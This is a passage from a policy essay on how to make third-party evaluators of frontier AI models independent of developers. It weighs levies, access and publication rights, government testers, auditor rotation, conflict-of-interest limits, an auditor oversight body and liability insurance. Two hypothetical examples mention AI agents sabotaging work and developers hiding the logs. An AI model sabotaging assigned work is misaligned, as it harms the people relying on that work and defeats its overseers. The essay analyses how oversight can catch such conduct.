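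Finding the people would be harder. Six teams of 25 would need 150 specialists, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that dedicated evaluation organisations, including government institutes, employed only a few hundred people full-time. In its first years, much of the levy might go toward higher salaries as evaluators competed for the same staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, who have many of the technical skills and fewer ties to developers.

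A levy on revenue would also miss a developer that sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has given product releases little priority. Koivula and Tlaie's levy on capital spending would apply to such a company earlier, though a developer that rents its computers might report little capital spending. A minimum fee for every developer above a compute threshold would be simpler.

### Rights to see records and to publish

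Even developers with little or no financial hold over their evaluators can control what those evaluators see or disclose. OpenAI gave SecureBio only four business days with GPT-6 Astra, and a grant from a pooled fund would not have given it more time. Transluce takes no payment for its work at OpenAI but still can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. AVERI took no compensation for its secure-enclave audit of a Google model, according to MINT Research, and its report remained confidential.

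A law giving evaluators a right of access would have to be specific. It could name the records an evaluator may demand, guarantee a minimum period such as the 20 business days in AEF-1, and fine developers that refuse. The EU already has some of these powers. In California, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts whether the state should require embedded evaluators and set standards for an adequate audit. Jefferson Public Radio reported in October that their recommendations were due in November.

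Auditors can also give developers less reason to withhold information. Brundage and colleagues say that when a company withholds information without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference. Suppose a developer claims that its agents never sabotaged any work in the past 12 weeks but withholds the logs for two of them. The auditor would report that the developer had failed to support the claim, rather than that the claim was confirmed for ten weeks, so the developer would gain little by hiding two bad weeks.

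The drawback is that more people see valuable secrets, and a developer will sometimes have a good reason to refuse. Someone outside both organisations therefore has to settle disputes quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration.

A right to publish raises a similar problem. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, a column in the Indian business newspaper Financial Express, proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide which dangerous details to withhold. The developer could correct errors, but the public version would still record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement. This is much better than letting the developer decide which of its own secrets are too sensitive to publish. The reviewer would need a deadline, because a warning is far less useful once the model has been on sale for three months.

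The White House accord provides neither right. It also gives no federal agency the job of checking that companies comply, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out.

### Government evaluators

A government can avoid private evaluators' financial ties to developers by testing models itself. Stein and colleagues recommend this for tests that are critical to public safety and need deep access to a model. They think private firms under public supervision could do most governance and security audits, as well as tests of what is publicly visible. They roughly estimate that a public body in the US or EU might need hundreds of employees for its share. Britain's AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, and CAISI has far fewer resources.

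Public bodies are exposed to political pressure. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he was unwilling to slow the industry's growth. CAISI is part of his Commerce Department, so a report that might delay an American company's main product could be unwelcome there. Political pressure can also make an evaluator too harsh. A government in a dispute with a developer might want its institute to find a problem, and outsiders would struggle to tell a justified warning from a politically motivated one.

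Developers can also offer experienced researchers far more than a civil service salary, so an institute may hire people early in their careers, train them and then lose them to the companies they were testing. Ministers could approve special pay scales, but they would have to defend paying model testers more than other highly skilled public employees, such as senior surgeons.

AISI and CAISI also have a reason to stay on good terms with developers, since they test under voluntary agreements. A statutory right of access would largely remove that reason. A budget set for several years and a legal duty to publish conclusions would give an institute some protection from ministers. None of this would make it fully independent of the government, so private evaluators who can disagree with the institute are useful.

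### Terms that end on a fixed date

An evaluator that can't be rehired has less future income to lose by reporting problems. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating evaluators after a set period, as Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies. The developer must also be unable to end the term early, or it could still punish a harsh report by dismissing the evaluator.

Before the experiment, Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with the same factory, and they still filed many false reports. An auditor that had to leave one factory could use its reputation for leniency to get hired by another. Fixed terms are therefore much more useful when a regulator assigns the evaluators than when developers choose them.

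Rotation also wastes some of what an evaluator learns. A team that needs six months to understand a developer's internal systems spends a sixth of a three-year term learning them, but half of a one-year term. A short overlap between the old and new teams would reduce this loss. The loss is also smaller in AI than in a slower industry, because a developer may have replaced many of those systems within three years anyway.

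### Other business, shares and jobs

If evaluators are banned from selling other services to the companies they audit, they have no side business to lose and don't judge their own earlier advice. Under a strict ban, Accenture would have to choose between selling services built on Claude and evaluating Claude. The research on accountants' consulting fees is mixed, so the case for a ban rests partly on common sense. A ban would be hardest on small organisations with few experts. A sensible rule would let an evaluator explain a fault and recommend a repair in its report, but not take a contract to make the repair.

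Regulators could also cap the share of an evaluator's income that comes from any one client. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions commonly treat 10% or 15% of annual fees as the point where a client threatens independence. An evaluator whose income came equally from six developers would get almost 17% from each, which exceeds both limits. To bring each share below 15%, it would need to get more than a tenth of its income from elsewhere, and to bring each below 10%, more than 40%. Brundage and colleagues think frontier AI may need a higher limit.

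They would forbid a lead auditor from owning any direct stake in the developer under audit. Other team members could own shares but would have to disclose them. An index fund that includes the developer is a smaller problem, though they think the rules for such cases need more work. Where former employees can't yet sell their shares, a law could require the developer to buy them back at an independent valuation, so that the developer doesn't decide how much a future evaluator receives.

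A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. Brundage and colleagues want one in both directions, while California's AB 1405 covers only moves from a developer to an auditor. Making evaluators' staff wait a year before joining any developer would make the work less attractive, in a field that already struggles to hire. A narrower rule could apply only to the developer that the person had evaluated, leaving her free to work for its competitors. A levy could pay her while she waits. If ten people a year each took six months' leave at half pay, on salaries of $300,000, it would cost $750,000 a year.

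If a long waiting period would exclude too many experts, Brundage and colleagues would let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. They acknowledge that the official leader might lead in name only while someone else does the real work. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, a practice that research on financial audits has linked to better results.

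### Legal protection for evaluators

An evaluator with a few million dollars can't afford a long lawsuit against a developer worth hundreds of billions, so it might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems, or soften a report that could lower the developer's share price. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a legal rule that would protect evaluators from lawsuits if they act in good faith, follow accepted practice and handle sensitive information responsibly. It would also stop developers from suspending evaluators' accounts for legitimate testing. Developers could already promise much of this by contract.

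Outside researchers have wanted such protection for years. It was one of the main requests at the October 2024 workshop that Freedom to Tinker described. Nicholas Carlini also complained there that researchers often don't know whom to tell about a flaw. Koivula and Tlaie propose adding a protected channel for evaluators to report a developer's interference, with penalties for retaliation.

A safe harbour could easily protect evaluators too much. Fear of lawsuits probably helps keep American accountants honest, and a complete shield would remove that fear for evaluators. The law should therefore protect an evaluator when a developer sues over an honest finding, but not when an injured person sues over a careless one. Brundage and colleagues warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable.

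### An oversight body for auditors

Desai (2026) asked "Who audits the AI auditors?" in a *Schellman CEO* article on the White House accord. Her firm sells AI assurance, so it has a stake in the answer. In American accounting, that role belongs to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron's collapse to oversee the auditors of listed companies.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for AI. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, fine them for serious violations and withdraw their accreditation if necessary. Governments would approve its standards, but it could pay its staff more than a government agency does. This would fill a large gap in California's system, which doesn't require routine inspections of auditors' work.

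The most useful inspection would have a separate team repeat part of an audit with the same access. If one auditor found no sign of sabotage in 500 transcripts and the inspectors found eight clear cases in the same 500, the body would have a specific discrepancy to investigate. It could also publish how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Both checks require the developer to preserve the evidence and let the inspectors see it, so the law creating the body would also have to give it a right of access.

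The body could become dependent on the companies or on the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest several sources of funding and a board with many members from outside both industries. They also want several governments to have the power to appoint and remove board members, so that no single government can control it. That would be hard to negotiate and might make the body slow. The body would also recruit from the same small group of experts as the evaluators. If it hired 40 people from a field of 400, evaluators would lose a tenth of their workforce.

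Brundage and colleagues suggest that donors, insurers and investors pay for public assessments of audit quality until a law is in place. In the summer of 2026, the chief executive of Google DeepMind called for a dedicated oversight body for frontier AI, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026), but overseeing developers is different from inspecting their auditors.

### Insurers with their own money at risk

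In an essay on private verifiers, which LawAI republished, law professor Gabriel Weil proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance. Because the insurer would have to pay when a developer is liable for harm caused by its model, it would want to know how dangerous the developer's work is, and could hire an evaluator such as METR or Apollo to find out. The evaluator's client would then be a company that stands to lose money if the report is too favourable.

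The insurer would set the premium using evidence such as training compute, evaluation results and how the developer deploys its models. It could raise the premium if the developer was hard to inspect, and could refuse to renew cover until the developer fixed a fault. A new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights would trigger a fresh assessment. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but would not have to judge the models.

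Weil takes American car insurance as his model. Nearly every state requires car owners to insure against harm they cause to others, and the insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. The insurers want accurate ratings because they pay the claims.

Supporters of private verifiers prefer to cite Underwriters Laboratories, a private certifier of product safety. Weil replies that it began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who wanted honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a kettle are usually the ones it might hurt, so they demand safe ones. A frontier model, however, may harm people who never bought it.

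Many insurers currently prefer to avoid the risk. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI systems. Insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Independent evaluators could supply some of that information. Weil points out that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before they had records of past losses.

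The proposal is weakest for the largest losses. Suppose a developer has $2 billion of cover, and its model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm to society is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $2 million because its payout is capped at $2 billion. If a $10 million safeguard halved the risk, society would gain $500 million a year but the insurer would save only $1 million, so it would have no financial reason to demand the safeguard.

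Weil concedes that for such risks an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor, and he wants public oversight for them. He would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them accountable for false ones. He argues that better containment and monitoring reduce small and large losses alike. This is probably true of many precautions, but not of a safeguard that matters only in a catastrophe, such as one against engineered pandemics.

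Rare losses are hard to price, even when the insurer can pay for them. If a loss has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of ten years without one is 0.99^10, or about 90%. An underwriter who charged half the right price would therefore probably look successful for a decade, and might collect bonuses and change jobs before anyone discovered the mistake.

Insurers also want to keep their customers. If one insurer required three months of safety work before a launch and another required only a questionnaire, a developer in a hurry would prefer the questionnaire. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, warns that insurers may charge too little in a new market to win customers and collect data on losses. He also expects large companies such as Google and Microsoft to use captives if the law allows it. Captives are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company,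 so they would be hardly more independent than the developer's own safety team.

Trout would therefore require only the few leading developers to buy insurance. The policies would cover specific catastrophic risks, with a limit of at least about $2 billion, and could not come from captives (insurers owned by the companies they insure). From conversations with insurers, he expects that some might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, or $18 million to $30 million a year for $300 million of cover. He expects the ordinary market to fail much above $500 million. Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company, which could benefit from compulsory insurance, though he says it did not fund the article.

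Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. As the only insurer for these risks, it wouldn't lose customers to a more lenient competitor. Its members would also have reason to watch one another, since each would help pay for the others' accidents. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes a similar case for sharing liability among developers and notes that many large American law firms insure one another this way. But the developers would own the organisation that judges them. If courts measured negligence against ordinary industry practice, all the members would benefit from keeping that practice undemanding. Trout recognises this danger and thinks compulsory insurance would work better under strict liability, where a developer pays for harm it causes even if it was careful.

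Developers could also raise more money to cover the largest risks by selling catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains. Investors put up money in advance and receive regular payments, but can lose that money if a defined disaster occurs. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory government insurance scheme with a fee for each large training run, based on the run's risk. A government can pay more than a private insurer, but it would need the expertise to set the fee and the courage to charge it to a popular company.

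Compulsory insurance seems a good way to pay for honest evaluations of common and moderately large harms, such as break-ins by AI agents, but it is a poor substitute for public oversight of catastrophic risks, which are the main reason for evaluating frontier models closely. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect insurance to help more with the everyday risks of using AI than with the deep uncertainties of developing frontier models.

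### Which remedies already exist

| Remedy | Dependence it mainly reduces | Where something similar exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Assignment by a regulator** | Choice | The Gujarat experiment; experts appointed by the European Commission |
| **Pooled fund or levy** | Payment | The Gujarat experiment; New York's charges for its own oversight office |
| **Legal right of access** | Access | The EU AI Act; Illinois audits from 2028 |
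| **Right to publish** | Publication | METR's agreement with Anthropic, by contract only |
| **Government evaluators** | Choice and payment | AISI and CAISI, though both rely on voluntary access |
| **Fixed, non-renewable terms** | Payment, through the hope of future work | Auditor rotation at British listed companies; Gujarat's three-year limit |
| **Ban on other services** | Payment, and the temptation to defend earlier advice | Restrictions on American company auditors; in part, California's AB 1405 |
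| **Limits on shares** | Payment, through personal wealth | Illinois audits from 2028; Apollo's own policy |
| **Cooling-off periods** | Career | AB 1405, for people moving from a developer to an auditor |
| **Legal protection** | Publication, by reducing the fear of lawsuits | Companies' disclosure policies in cybersecurity |
| **Oversight body for auditors** | None directly, but it makes leniency easier to detect | The PCAOB, for American company auditors |
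| **Compulsory liability insurance** | Payment, if the insurer hires the evaluator | Car insurance and nuclear power, but not frontier AI |
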